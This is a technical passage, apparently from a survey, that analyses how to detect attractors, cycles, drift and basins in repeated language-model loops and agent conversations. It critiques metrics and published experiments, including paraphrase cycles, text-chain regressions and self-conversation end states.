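*Random Walks on Hyperspheres of Arbitrary Dimensions* proves the exponential decay for continuous diffusion in any number of dimensions. *High dimensional chaotic systems which behave like random walks in state space* (2019) tests the resulting curve in a simulation with 100,000 dimensions. With r = 0.95 the numbers are:

| Step | Expected squared distance from the start |
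|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.80 |
| 50 | 1.85 |
| 100 | 1.99 |

On the sphere, spread levels off at 2, the average squared distance between unrelated points. Opposite points have a squared distance of 4, but a random walk does not tend towards the far side. In flat space, the same steps would give a spread of 1.0 at step 10 and 5.0 at step 50.

The formula has the same form as the one for the pulled-back process, M(k) = 2V(1 − φ^k), where V is the plateau variance. If r = φ, the two curves have exactly the same shape. An agent that is being pulled back therefore can't be distinguished from one that is wandering freely over the sphere by fitting the curve's shape alone. The curve's final height does distinguish them, because a free walk ends at the ceiling while an attractor holds the curve below it.

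For real embeddings the ceiling is lower than 2, because even unrelated texts tend to have a high cosine similarity. If that similarity averages c, the average squared distance between them is 2(1 − c). With c = 0.6, a loop that wandered over every subject in the language would level off at 0.8, and an analyst who compared this with 2 would wrongly conclude that the loop had an attractor. It is safer to measure the ceiling by embedding texts from unrelated runs and averaging the squared distances between them. If the task keeps every reply on tax law, the comparison texts should be a varied set about tax law, since otherwise the test only shows that the agent stayed on its subject.

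A free walk with large steps reaches the ceiling almost at once. Tacheny gives the typical distance between neighbouring sentences in his negating loop as about 1.0. If he measured it on the raw embeddings, that corresponds to a cosine of 0.5, and a free walk with steps of that size gets within about 3% of the ceiling in five steps. The other 45 steps of his run can't show whether the spread is growing, because it has almost no room left to grow. His rewriting loop is more informative. Its similarity to the starting sentence settled near 0.75 on his calibrated scale, which is within the range of highly similar pairs and well above the level of unrelated texts. The ceiling alone therefore does not explain the plateau, though this result comes from one run with one starting sentence.

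### Comparing movement within runs and distance between runs

A plateau below the ceiling in one run still leaves open whether other runs would end up in the same place. To find out, the analyst compares M with the distance between runs at the same step:

B(t) = average of |xᵢ(t) − xⱼ(t)|² over all pairs of runs

B is twice the variance across runs, which puts it on the same scale as M. In the pulled-back process both level off at 20.5, because two runs at the same late step and two distant steps of one run are all draws from the same region. In the earlier example where half the coding assistant's copies settle 10 units above the average and half 10 below, M within each run still levels off at 20.5, but B levels off at about 220. For random walkers with a step variance of 1, the average squared distance after t steps is t between a run and its start, and 2t between two runs.

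| Pattern | Movement within a run | Distance between runs |
|---|---|---|
| One attractor | Levels off below the ceiling | Levels off at the same height |
| Several attractors | Levels off below the ceiling | Levels off well above the within-run plateau |
| Diffusion | Small at lag 1, keeps growing with the lag | Keeps growing with time until it meets the ceiling |
| Memoryless scatter | At full height from lag 1 | At the same height almost from the start |

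Comparing movement within runs with the distance between them works only if the analyst leaves out the early part of each run, when the run is still moving away from its starting state. If movement within runs keeps growing while the distance between them stays small, the runs are drifting together. Narrow memoryless scatter is an attractor with a very short relaxation time, so only wide scatter, near the maximum possible spread, needs its own label.

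The second row is the least certain, because runs that look trapped in separate regions may only be crossing between them very slowly. Wang, Wei and colleagues point out that the two cases can't be distinguished from single trajectories. Running more steps helps, since slow crossings would eventually raise M towards B.

An agent can move steadily within a run even when its attractor is tiny. In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026), rewriting loops that always picked the most likely token soon repeated one sentence or alternated between a few near-paraphrases. If a loop alternates between exactly two texts, M is zero at every even lag.

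It also matters whether the distances are squared. *Entropy in Conversational AI* (2026) followed pairs of initially identical agents for 40 turns, with ten pairs in the confirmatory analysis, and describes their divergence as saturating. Halfway through, the divergence was 0.66 of its final value. For random walkers that start together, the squared distance at the halfway point is 0.5 of its final value, but the plain distance is 0.71 of it, because plain distance grows as the square root of time. Its curve therefore flattens even though the distance has no limit. A ratio of 0.66 is a sign of levelling off only if the divergence measure behaves like a squared distance.

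### How fast do nearly identical runs separate?

Runs can also move apart because the system magnifies small differences. To isolate this effect, the experimenter starts two runs from almost the same state, removes the randomness (or gives both runs the same random numbers) and follows the distance d between them. The *finite-time Lyapunov exponent* over K steps is

λ(K) = (1/K) ln[d(K)/d(0)]

If d grows from 0.001 to 0.020 in ten steps, λ is 0.30 per step and the gap doubles about every 2.3 steps. A negative λ means the gap shrinks. In the two models of a score, noise shared by two runs cancels when one run is subtracted from the other. The gap between two random walkers then stays constant, so λ is 0. In the pulled-back process, the gap shrinks by 5% a step, so λ is −0.05. A random walk therefore spreads without magnifying the gap between runs, and neither a positive λ nor a growing variance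 implies the other.

Over short spans, λ depends on where the run starts and which small change the experimenter makes. *Tracking Finite-Time Lyapunov Exponents to Robustify Neural ODEs* (2026) warns that these differences can be large. For language models, *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) says that nobody has measured the exponent over generated tokens and lists this as an open problem.

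In *Chaos in reason* (July 2026), Jaca, Török and Benedek tried to estimate how spread grows in a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. They used a small distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 with 1.5 billion parameters and had it always pick the most likely token. Without changing the prompt's wording, they added a tiny random change to the numbers that encode it. The change had to be large enough to stand out from rounding error but small enough not to alter the first token. They then compared the final-layer hidden states, the internal numbers from which the model computes its next token, averaged over windows of 16 tokens.

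In about 90% of pairs, the disturbance stayed latent at first. Both runs produced the same tokens, and the distance between their hidden states often shrank, which gives a negative λ. Then at some step the difference changed the choice of one token. The two runs now had different texts to continue, and the distance quickly jumped to its ceiling. An exponential curve fits such a path badly. The value of λ depends mostly on how much of the flat stretch and how much of the jump fall inside the chosen interval, so Jaca and colleagues conclude that they cannot give a robust global exponent. They recommend recording the *first-divergence time* instead, which is the number of tokens until the two runs first choose differently. The rise looked smoother when they embedded whole sentences, but they attribute this to the averaging that a sentence embedding does, so the smooth curve is not evidence of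 exponential growth.

In a further test relevant to the context-update rule, they limited how many previous tokens the model could see. With very short windows the runs separated almost immediately, and with long ones they separated after a delay. At intermediate lengths the runs never separated, because the altered prompt left the window before it had changed any generated token. A rule that drops old text may erase a disturbance in the same way, provided nothing the agent has written since then reflects it.

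The trajectory results come from a single small model without sampling, but the jump is probably general, since any model that conditions on its own text will compute different probabilities once that text differs. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) found it in coding agents. Two runs of Qwen3-32B on the same programming task at temperature 0 were identical for 93 tokens, differed at the 94th and ended with opposite outcomes. In *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions* (2026), committees of five agents discussed a policy choice for 20 rounds. Exact reruns were identical under fully deterministic execution, but rewording the scenario without changing its meaning made the committees' preferences diverge over time and sometimes changed the decision.

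None of this rules out an attractor. For example, a rule can update two numbers, x and y. At each step x doubles and drops its whole part (0.8 becomes 1.6 and then 0.6), while y moves halfway to 20. One copy starts at x = 0.300 and y = 50, and another at x = 0.301 and y = 0. The gap in x doubles at every step, so λ for x is 0.69, and after eight steps the two values are 0.800 and 0.056. By then y is 20.1 in one copy and 19.9 in the other. Every starting point ends up in the same narrow strip, with y close to 20 and x between 0 and 1, and the effect of a push away from the strip dies out. Inside the strip, the x values of two copies soon show no sign that they started close together. Doubling stretches small gaps, while dropping the whole part keeps x between 0 and 1.

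For the coding assistant, x could be the exact wording of its comments and y the share of lines that have a comment. Two copies may be writing different sentences within a minute and still both return to commenting 20 lines per hundred. A tester who expected a disturbed copy's wording to match an undisturbed copy's again would miss the attractor, because even two undisturbed copies would not keep matching word for word.

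Jaca and colleagues treat sensitivity combined with boundedness as a hallmark of chaos and suggest that the model's runs move on a chaotic attractor. But normalisation inside the model keeps the hidden states bounded regardless of the text. The evidence for an attractor would be stronger if separated runs stopped moving apart at a distance clearly below the distance between unrelated texts.

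## Do simple text loops settle?

The measurements are easiest to apply to a loop in which a model repeatedly transforms its own latest text, without notes or tools. In most published experiments, such loops soon produce little that is new. Some reach a text that hardly changes, and many alternate between two versions. But the prompts often ask for small changes, and few experimenters have compared repeated runs, so the evidence for attractors is weaker than these results suggest.

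### Two runs with opposite prompts

Tacheny ran his rewriting and negating loops for 50 steps each on an eight-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Both began with the sentence "Music has the power to connect people across cultures and generations." In the rewriting loop, he prompted the model to make the sentence slightly more natural and fluent while preserving its meaning exactly, and in the negating loop, he prompted it to write a summary and then a complete negation.

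He sorts loops into three regimes. A *contractive* loop eventually stays within a single cluster of similar texts, an *oscillatory* loop alternates among a few clusters that it keeps revisiting, and an *exploratory* loop never settles into a stable cluster. A cluster is a stretch of consecutive steps that passes two tests:

similarity between neighbouring texts ≥ 0.8

largest value of (1 − similarity to the cluster's centre) < ρ

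Here ρ is the dispersion limit. The rule also has a *patience* of two, so a cluster closes at the third failed step in a row. Failed steps inside a cluster count as outliers and don't affect its centre.

Under the rewriting prompt, the similarity between neighbouring sentences stayed between 0.82 and 0.95. Tacheny found clusters at all three dispersion limits he tried and classed the loop as contractive.

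| Dispersion limit ρ | Clusters | Steps covered | Outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 | 0–3, 6–12, 15–17, 20–27, 30–47 | 18 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0–18, 21–50 | 15 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0–50 | 13 |

Under the negating prompt, similarity to the start was mostly below 0.2 and no cluster appeared at any of the three limits, so the loop was labelled exploratory.

### How much the clusters prove

The step size in each loop follows from its prompt, and Tacheny says he chose the two prompts as extremes. The rewriting loop's plateau, near 0.75 in similarity to the start, is more informative. The model saw only the latest sentence, so an instruction to preserve its meaning limits each step but not the total distance from the start. Small losses of meaning could have accumulated, and some did. "Generations" had become "different eras" by step 1, and the last sentence contains "time zones". Even so, the similarity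 to the start stopped falling.

The clusters are weaker evidence. A slowly drifting run would also produce the fall from five clusters to one, which Tacheny takes as a sign that his conclusion holds at every resolution. The run would stay near one centre for a while, then three outliers in a row would open a new cluster further on. Every gap between clusters in the table is two steps long, which is the number of consecutive outliers the rule tolerates, so each new cluster apparently opened as soon as the previous one closed. The patience setting also allows, in principle, two thirds of the steps in a cluster to be outliers, and in the cluster that covers steps 15 to 17, two of the three are.

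The last cluster is the longest at both tighter limits, which is some evidence that the run slowed down. Tacheny also points to falling dispersion within clusters. Dispersion does fall at ρ = 0.2, from 0.18 to 0.15, but at ρ = 0.1 it ends higher than it started (0.06, 0.04, 0.04, 0.10, 0.08).

Sentence length is a simpler measure, and it shows less sign of settling. Tacheny prints the sentences, so their words can be counted. The starting sentence has 11 words. The average is 16 over steps 1 to 10, 23 over steps 21 to 30, 21 over steps 31 to 40 and 27 over steps 41 to 50. One run is too little to establish a trend, but it is hard to conclude from these numbers that the length had stopped growing.

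Repeated runs would help most. Tacheny shows only one run per prompt, so we can't tell whether a second rewriting run would finish in the same place. He acknowledges that he used one model, one sampling setting and one embedding function, and that 50 steps may be too few to reveal slow convergence or late instability. He also says he can't formally rule out a cluster forming in the negating loop if it ran longer.

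### Alternation between two versions

The negating loop moved far from its start almost at once because it dropped the subject of music by step 3. Wandering, memoryless scatter or a cycle could explain this, but the printed sentences fit a cycle best. From step 20 to step 50, every even-numbered sentence describes reality or truth as fluid, subjective or chaotic, and every odd-numbered one describes it as fixed or ordered.

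Tacheny's rule cannot detect this. Each negation makes neighbouring sentences dissimilar, so the similarity test fails at every step and no cluster can form on either side. The rule therefore could not have classed the loop as oscillatory. Comparing each sentence with the one two steps earlier would be a fairer test, although an embedding may place a sentence close to its negation because the two share many words.

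Even the rewriting loop shows traces of alternation. From step 3 to step 13, the sentence switches at every step between bridging cultural divides and transcending cultural boundaries, and it does so again from step 18 to step 24.

The evidence for the two-step paraphrasing cycles that Wang and colleagues reported is much broader. They used 1,000 English sentences, 300 English paragraphs and 400 Chinese sentences, and models from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen and GPT-4o families. They measured how far apart two texts are by edit distance d, the share of characters that must change to turn one into the other. Their score for a two-step cycle is

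τ = 1 − average of d(T(i), T(i−2))

where T(i) is the text after round i. On English sentences, τ was 0.60 for Llama-3-70B and 0.83 for GPT-4o-mini. A text that has stopped changing also scores 1, so τ is evidence of a cycle only if neighbouring texts are further apart than texts two rounds apart. They were. In one test on paragraphs, the average distance was 0.33 over two rounds, compared with 0.68 between a text and its direct paraphrase.

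Wang and colleagues propose that the loop alternates between two texts because paraphrasing is invertible. If B is a good paraphrase of A, then A is also a good paraphrase of B, and after a few rounds the model can predict A from B as easily as B from A. It can then follow an instruction to reword the text by returning to the previous version. In a further test, they also showed the model the previous version and required the new text to differ from both that version and the current one. The loop moved to a cycle of three, which supports their explanation.

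They also tried to break the cycle. It persisted when they picked randomly among four prompts at each round, rotated among four models, or raised the temperature to as high as 1.5. Other changes weakened it to varying degrees.

| Change to the loop | τ without the change | τ with the change |
|---|---|---|
| A prompt demanding varied vocabulary and sentence structure | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Synonyms substituted in 5% of the text after each round | 0.77 | 0.73 |
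| Random insertions or deletions in 5% of the text | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Words swapped in 5% of the text | 0.77 | 0.62 |

The edits themselves may cause part of the fall in the last three rows, because new edits in every round make any two texts differ a little more.

The rule for choosing which paraphrase to keep also affects how strongly the loop cycles. In the main experiments, the program generated ten candidates per round and passed on the most probable one, which steers the loop towards wordings the model is already likely to produce. Picking a candidate at random reduced the periodicity. A loop that samples a single reply, as most agents do, may therefore cycle less strongly than these results suggest. The effect of the selection rule illustrates why Kaplanski argues for analysing the whole loop rather than the model alone.

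### Loops that nearly stop

A prompt that asks for improvement instead of new wording can lead to a text that hardly changes. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, had GPT-5.5 revise 50 abstracts of machine-learning papers ten times each. At the default temperature, the average edit distance between neighbouring versions closely followed

Δ(t) ≈ 0.0585 e^(−0.923t) + 0.0070

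The amount of editing above the floor of 0.0070 shrinks to about 40% of its previous value each round, so nearly all the editing happens in the first few rounds. Every abstract converged by the study's criterion, which requires edits below 2% and length changes below 3% twice in a row.

The prompt again called for much of this behaviour, with instructions to leave a sentence unchanged if it was already optimal and to avoid unnecessary paraphrase. The original abstracts were also close to the final versions. At temperature 0, the first revision changed only about 6% of the text, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the model would turn a very different draft into the same final text.

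Δ also measures the size of each step, and small steps can add up. If each round changed a randomly chosen 0.7% of the text, a hundred more rounds would replace about half of it. The edits may instead go back and forth over the same commas and hyphens, in which case the abstract has settled. Comparing versions many rounds apart would show which is happening.

An unchanged text also doesn't mean that the loop has stopped for good. At the default temperature, 94% of the abstracts came back unchanged from at least one revision, but only 56% came back unchanged from the last one. Even at temperature 0, where a text that comes back unchanged once should stay unchanged, the figures were 100% and 92%. A few texts therefore changed after coming back unchanged, presumably because the provider's system doesn't reproduce its outputs perfectly.

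### Longer runs, repeats and a baseline

The best-controlled experiment of this kind used programs instead of sentences. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) had models modify a short program 300 times and accepted every valid change, whether or not it improved the program. The programs were written in a small language for steering an agent around a grid. Programs in this language are easy to compare exactly, so the researchers could count distinct ones without an embedding. They also counted *skeletons*, which keep a program's structure but replace details such as "turn left" with a general label.

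They tested each prompt with Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite in 30 runs from the same starting program. As a baseline, they ran a conventional mutation program that replaces a random part of the code with randomly generated code. The table gives the average counts per run.

| What the prompt asked for | Distinct programs | Distinct skeletons |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory modifications | 269 | 140 |
| Minor but meaningful modifications | 52 | 6 |
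| A slight restructuring | 44 | 16 |
| A small mutation | 52 | 1.7 |
| Random baseline, no language model | about 270 | about 143 |

Three of the prompts call for small changes, but that alone doesn't explain the repetition, because small random changes would keep producing new programs. In these loops the number of new programs levelled off after 50 to 100 steps. One run spent most of its 300 steps alternating between two programs, much as in the paraphrasing loops. The skeleton counts are weaker evidence, since a model that only swapped one direction for another would stay on a single skeleton even if it chose at random. A baseline that made random changes as small as the model's would separate the effect of small changes from any tendency to settle.

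The result depends heavily on the set-up. Across 50 prompts and three starting programs, 71% of runs contained fewer than 100 distinct programs, but prompts with similar meanings sometimes gave very different counts. Runs with Claude Sonnet 4 contained as few as 6 distinct programs, and runs using GPT-5 Mini with reasoning contained as many as 301, the maximum for 300 steps. These model comparisons rest on one run per prompt. A high count may mean that the model is moving ever further from the starting program, or that it is writing new variations on one design.

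Gurkan and colleagues cite a study by Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2026) of loops that alternate between pictures and words. One model draws an image from a description, another describes the image, and the cycle repeats. Across 700 separate runs at seven temperature settings, the loops converged on 12 dominant visual motifs. With so many runs, the result is much less likely to be an accident of one trajectory, and it suggests that the loops can settle into several states rather than just one. The exact number depends on how finely one groups the images, and a list of motifs doesn't show whether a run would return to its motif after a disturbance.

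*Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models* (2026) uses a weaker test on a similar loop. It infers rapid convergence from the similarity between consecutive images, which generally rose above 0.75 from the second round. But consecutive images can be this similar even if later images end up almost unrelated to the first. If each round turned the image embedding in a new random direction, keeping a cosine of 0.75 with the previous embedding, the expected cosine with the first embedding would be only 0.06 after ten rounds.

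### What agents have that text loops lack

All these loops repeat one instruction or a small set of instructions, and their only new input is the randomness of sampling. An agent, by contrast, has a goal that its latest text may not mention. The coding assistant, for example, has to produce software that passes its tests, which can pull it back towards working code even while its style changes. Its tasks also keep changing, so it can't satisfy the next request by restoring the previous version, as a paraphrasing loop can.

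Tools bring in outside information, such as an error message or a colleague's edit, which may knock the agent out of a cycle or correct a drift that a closed loop would continue. An agent's memory is also selective. In most of the loops above, only the latest text carries over to the next step, but the assistant can load a note it hasn't read for weeks, which may bring back a habit that had disappeared from its recent work.

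## How are basins found, and how large are they?

A loop may have several attractors, and which one a run reaches can depend on where it started. To find out how much each one matters, an experimenter starts runs from many different states and counts how many reach each attractor.

For the coding assistant, a researcher could collect the first notes from 200 real projects, start one copy of the assistant from each, and have every copy work through 100 tasks. Suppose 150 copies finish near 20 comment lines per hundred and 50 finish near 45. If both levels are attractors, their basins contain about 75% and 25% of the starting notes.

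Grouping runs by their last step alone can make a single cycle look like two attractors. If a loop alternates between two texts, some runs will stop on one and some on the other. Averaging over the last ten or twenty steps avoids this. Comparing two late stretches, such as tasks 81 to 90 and 91 to 100, shows whether runs are still moving between groups.

### Basin stability

Menck, Heitzig and colleagues (2013), in *How basin stability complements the linear-stability paradigm*, use this kind of count as a measure of stability. They draw T starting states at random from a region Q, count the M that reach the attractor, and estimate

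basin stability S = M/T, with a standard error of √(S(1 − S)/T)

With 500 starts, the standard error is at most about 0.022, however many variables the system has. A sample can still miss a very small basin.

One of their examples is a simplified model of the Amazon rainforest. Forest cover C grows at a rate r and dies at a rate x, but growth stops when C falls below a critical level, because the trees supply part of their own rain. With r = 1 and x = 0.2, the forest settles at 80% cover. If the critical level is 0.3, 70% of starting values between 0 and 1 lead to forest and the rest to savanna. If a drier climate raises the critical level to 0.6, only 40% lead to forest. Yet small disturbances from 80% cover die away equally fast in both climates, so someone who tested only those would not notice that the basin had shrunk.

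The share also depends on which starts we sample. If we sample only starting covers between 0.5 and 1, the two figures become 100% and 80%, although the forest is the same. *Potentials and limits to basin stability estimation* therefore treats basin stability as a probability given a distribution of perturbations. For an agent, there's no obvious way to sample "all possible notes" evenly. A share measured on first notes from real projects can help predict how new projects will turn out, but it may be badly wrong for notes an attacker writes.

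Menck and colleagues define basins for deterministic systems and mention that random ones need a probabilistic version. In a language-model loop, a start may lead to attractor A in 70% of runs and B in 30%. A's basin share is then the average probability of reaching A across the starts. A share of 50% could mean that half the starts always lead to A, or that every start leads to A half the time. Running each start several times helps distinguish these cases. If a start is equally likely to lead to A or B, five runs from it will all reach the same attractor only about 6% of the time. But five runs from one start don't count as five starts in the formula for the standard error, because whatever makes that start lead to A may affect all five.

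### Predicting the end from the start

When the observable is a single number, a regression can replace the grouping. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) passed texts along chains of model calls, where each call received only the previous text. They started from 20 human-written texts (scientific abstracts, news articles and social media comments) chosen to cover a wide range of toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length. They ran five chains of 50 generations from each text, for six models and three tasks: rephrasing the text, writing a new one inspired by it, and continuing it.

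For each model, task and property, they fitted a line to the resulting 100 chains:

value after 50 generations = I + s × starting value

If the next 50 generations act in the same way, we can apply the line again to its own output. A value l that the line leaves unchanged must satisfy l = I + s·l, which gives

l = I/(1 − s)

After k blocks of 50 generations, the predicted distance from l is s^k times the starting distance, so the values approach l if s is between −1 and 1. Perez and colleagues call l the attractor's position and 1 − s its strength, so a slope s of 0 gives the full strength of 1.

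Suppose the coding assistant had I = 12 and s = 0.4 over 50 tasks. The fixed point is 12/(1 − 0.4) = 20 comment lines. Copies that start at 10 and 30 comment lines would average 16 and 24 after 50 tasks, and 18.4 and 21.6 after 100. Over 50 tasks, s is φ^50 in the pulled-back process, which is about 0.08 for φ = 0.95, and 1 in a random walk without limits.

Every combination of model, task and property had a slope that implied a fixed point. The differences in strength below come from a single statistical model fitted to all the combinations.

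| Comparison | Difference in strength (95% credible interval) |
|---|---|
| Continuing, compared with rephrasing | 0.22 to 0.42 |
| Continuing, compared with taking inspiration | 0.08 to 0.28 |
| Taking inspiration, compared with rephrasing | 0.04 to 0.24 |
| Toxicity, compared with positivity | 0.13 to 0.36 |
| Toxicity, compared with difficulty | 0.13 to 0.36 |
| Toxicity, compared with length | 0.24 to 0.47 |

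One hostile message shows how the task can affect the way a text changes. Its writer complained that a former friend had falsely accused the writer of lying and sneered at the writer's service in Vietnam. After 50 generations of rephrasing by GPT-3.5, the message still ended the friendship over those insults. In a chain where GPT-3.5 continued the text instead, it had become a tender farewell to a friend who had died.

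### What a flat line leaves open

A slope near 0 shows that the end no longer depends on the start. An attractor can cause this, but so can a random walk between fixed limits.

If the reviewer's rating moves at random between 1 and 5 with a step variance of 0.05, bouncing back at either end, and the starting ratings are spread evenly over the scale, the slope after 50 steps is 0.46. Doubling the size of the steps lowers the slope to 0.05. The regression then gives a fixed point at 3 with a strength of 0.95, although nothing pulls the ratings towards 3.

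This matters for the main result because less constrained tasks allow larger changes per step. Perez and colleagues tested their interpretation by asking Llama-3-8B for changes ranging from "very minor" to "radical". Strength rose with the size of the change for every property except length. Strength also rose with temperature in the rephrasing and inspiration tasks. Larger random steps within limits would also produce both results, so neither is good evidence of a stronger pull.

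The end values are more informative. A free walk would spread them over the whole scale, but toxicity quickly narrowed to a peak near 0. A free walk would also give every model the same average resting level, in the middle of the scale, but Llama-3-8B's resting level for positivity was 0.20 to 0.70 lower than GPT-4o-mini's on a scale from −1 to 1. Something other than the limits of the scale must cause that difference. For length and difficulty, the intervals for this difference are about as wide as the statistical model's priors alone would make them, so they don't show whether the models' resting levels differ.

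A single line also can't represent two attractors. For both Llama models, the positivity values ended up in two separate peaks. Suppose runs end at −0.9 or +0.9 with equal probability, whatever their start. The slope is then 0 and the fixed point is 0, where no run ends. If instead every negative start leads to −0.9 and every positive start to +0.9, and the starts are spread evenly, the slope is 1.35 and the formula gives no attractor, although every run has settled. Plotting the end values against the starting values would reveal both cases.

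### Do separate end regions show attraction?

In Ko and Geiping's debates, the starts differ in topic rather than in a score. Two copies of one model argued for and against each of 20 controversial policies for 20 turns (10 for Claude Opus 4.5). Ko and Geiping then asked whether each model's final replies occupy a region of their own. Their basin separation score for model A is

S(A) = (average squared distance between A's end points and those of the nearest other model) / (average squared distance of A's end points from their own centre)

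The values range from 1.50 for Nemotron to 4.08 for Gemini Flash. The score cannot be below 1, although Ko and Geiping treat any value above 1 as a sign of separation. The average squared distance between two groups equals the scatter of the first, plus the scatter of the second, plus the squared distance between their centres. Dividing by the scatter of the first group gives 1 plus a non-negative term. Two models whose end points came from the same distribution would score about 2.

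Gemini Flash's 4.08 is the sum of 1 from its own scatter, 1.99 from the larger scatter of its nearest neighbour, GPT-4o mini, and 1.09 from the distance between their centres. Nemotron's nearest neighbour is Gemini Flash, and Gemini Flash's end points are on average closer to the centre of Nemotron's region than Nemotron's own end points are.

Shuffling the model labels gives better evidence of a real difference between models. Ko and Geiping calculated how much closer end points are to others from the same model than to those of the nearest other model (the *silhouette*, which runs from −1 to 1). It was only 0.066, but fewer than one in a thousand random relabellings matched it. Grouping by topic instead gave −0.032, but they had already subtracted each topic's average from the embeddings, which removes most of the grouping by topic. The negative value is therefore weak support for their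 conclusion that model identity matters more than topic. A more direct test of the regions would compute each model's centre from 19 topics and count how often end points on the twentieth are nearest to their own model's centre.

A persistent difference in style could produce even perfectly separate regions. If one model always writes in bullet points and another in long paragraphs, their replies will lie apart from the first to the last, even if neither conversation moves towards a particular region.

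In Ko and Geiping's data, the models' average paths start close together and separate over the turns. The average agreement score rose from 0.28 in the first three turns to 0.69 in the last three, while the share of rebuttal fell from 0.16 to 0.06. The end regions were also reproducible. They appeared when both copies were neutral discussants instead of opponents, and selected debates repeated with three random seeds ended in comparable places.

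But it's less clear that the conversations had stopped changing, because they were still moving away from the opening topic at turn 20. If runs from different topics were entering one region, they should move closer together, which happened for three models (Gemini Flash, GPT-4o mini and Qwen 3.5). For the other five, the spread across topics grew by between 31% and 159%. Part of that growth may come from the baseline. Most models have exactly the same spread at turn 1, probably because turn 1 is the shared opening message. A direct test of attraction would start a conversation from another model's typical late replies and see whether it moves back.

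Ko and Geiping's debates between different models come fairly close to that test. On average, the final replies of two different models were 23.6% closer together than those models' final replies in debates with their own copies. For GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano the figure was 68%, while Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash were 1.3% further apart. To see which model moved, they calculated

pull on A = (m − a)·(b − a) / |b − a|²

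where a and b are the end points of the two models when each debates itself, and m is A's end point when it debates B. The pull is 0 if A hasn't moved in B's direction and 1 if it has moved all the way. It averaged 0.27 for Claude Haiku and 0.67 for GPT-4.1 nano.

These values are probably too high, because chance variation in a enters both m − a and b − a. If B had no influence, and the two models had the same average end point on a topic and equally variable runs, the expected pull would still be about 0.5. Repeated runs on each topic would show how large the bias is. This bias is unlikely to explain Claude Haiku's dominance over Gemini Flash, because Haiku's end points are more scattered, which should make Haiku look more easily pulled. Haiku's influence is also directly visible in the replies. Haiku commented on the conversation itself far more than the other models did, and its partners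 did so more often when debating Haiku than when debating themselves.

This influence doesn't show whether the model has an attractor, because the partner keeps influencing the model at every turn. A model without an attractor could still imitate its partner's style.

### "Spiritual bliss" and other end states

The best-known end state in conversations between two copies of one model comes from Claude Opus 4. Anthropic called it the "spiritual bliss" attractor state in the model's 2025 system card, a document on its testing and safety. According to a passage of the card quoted by the forum user nightpool, the conversations moved from philosophy to profuse gratitude and then to spiritual or poetic themes. By turn 30, most were about cosmic unity or collective consciousness, and they commonly included Sanskrit, emoji or blank messages.

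Ko and Geiping put the share of conversations that followed this progression at over 90%. That is effectively a basin share for one distribution of starts, in which two copies have an open invitation to talk and no task. In automated tests where the model had a task or role, about 13% of conversations entered the state within 50 turns. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since the other participant in the tests behaved differently from a second copy. But they show that the model can reach the state from quite different starts, and that the share falls sharply when the model has something else to do.

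Later models' conversations ended up on different topics. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a summary of tests by Anthropic, gives the most common topic in 200 conversations of 30 turns for each model. The wording of the opening instruction varied between conversations.

| Model | Most common topic | Approximate share |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Consciousness | 72% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Consciousness | 35% |
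| Claude Opus 4.6 | Performativity | 46% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | The conversation itself | 50% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Uncertainty | 50% |

The gap between the 35% for Opus 4 and the earlier 90% isn't evidence that the pattern became rarer, because a topic label and a progression in three phases are different measurements. A common topic also isn't necessarily an end state. The result for Haiku is more convincing, because the same habit stood out in Ko and Geiping's debates, which had assigned topics and different prompts.

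Other developers' models have their own patterns. *models have some pretty funny attractor states* had pairs of copies of each model talk for 30 turns from five different opening prompts, and found roughly consistent end states for each model. All five prompts were invitations to talk about anything, so they cover only a small part of the possible openings. In a separate conversation that began with climbing, two copies of GPT-5.2 ended up repeating two short lines about climbing grades word for word. Nobody disturbed these conversations to see whether they would return to the same end states, so it is still a hypothesis that these states are attractors.

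### Clusters that aren't there

Experimenters often group end points with *k-means*. They choose a number of groups, k, and the algorithm places k centres among the points. It assigns each point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats these two steps until the groups stop changing. It normally returns k groups even if the data contain no distinct groups.

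Such groups can look convincing even in the wandering ratings, which after a long time are spread evenly between 1 and 5. With k = 2, the algorithm cuts the scale at 3, and the two groups account for 75% of the variance. The average silhouette is 0.63, which an analyst could easily read as clear separation. With k = 4, the share of variance rises to 94%.

The number of groups, k, also affects any result based on them. If the endpoints of the runs form one structureless cloud and the algorithm cuts it into k equal parts, two independent runs will end in different parts with probability 1 − 1/k, which is 50% for two parts and 80% for five. Researchers should therefore recompute a stochastic floor such as Kaplanski's for several values of k. Real groups should keep roughly the same members when k changes by one or two, except where one group splits or two merge.

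Bricknell (2026), in *Mapping LLM attractor states*, fed 1,000 long conversations to DeepSeek V3, asked the model at the end of each to describe what felt "most alive" in it, and embedded the answers. He compressed the embeddings to 50 dimensions with UMAP, a method that tries to keep neighbouring points together. Four criteria for choosing the number of clusters all gave five. Their agreement is weaker evidence than four independent confirmations, because all four used UMAP's output and UMAP can exaggerate gaps between points. A commenter on the post proposed repeating the analysis with a very different final question. If the clusters disappeared, they would reflect the question as well as the model.

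Bricknell could also partly predict the cluster from the original conversation, with an agreement of 0.505 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Basins would produce this result because where a text starts determines where it ends up, but so would answers that merely echo the conversation. Echoing could explain the "sensual" cluster, for example, since about 20% of the conversations were close to pornographic. Clustering the starting texts as well helps to distinguish the two explanations. If the starting texts already form the same groups with the same spread, the loop has only preserved those groups. A basin should bring together texts that started further apart.

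Another check uses held-out runs. The analyst finds the centres using runs from half of the starting states, then assigns each run from the other half to its nearest centre. The check succeeds if the held-out runs also leave gaps between the groups and clustering them separately produces nearly the same centres. The assignment alone is not evidence, because every run has a nearest centre. All runs from one starting state must stay in the same half, otherwise the check only shows that repeated runs resemble each other.

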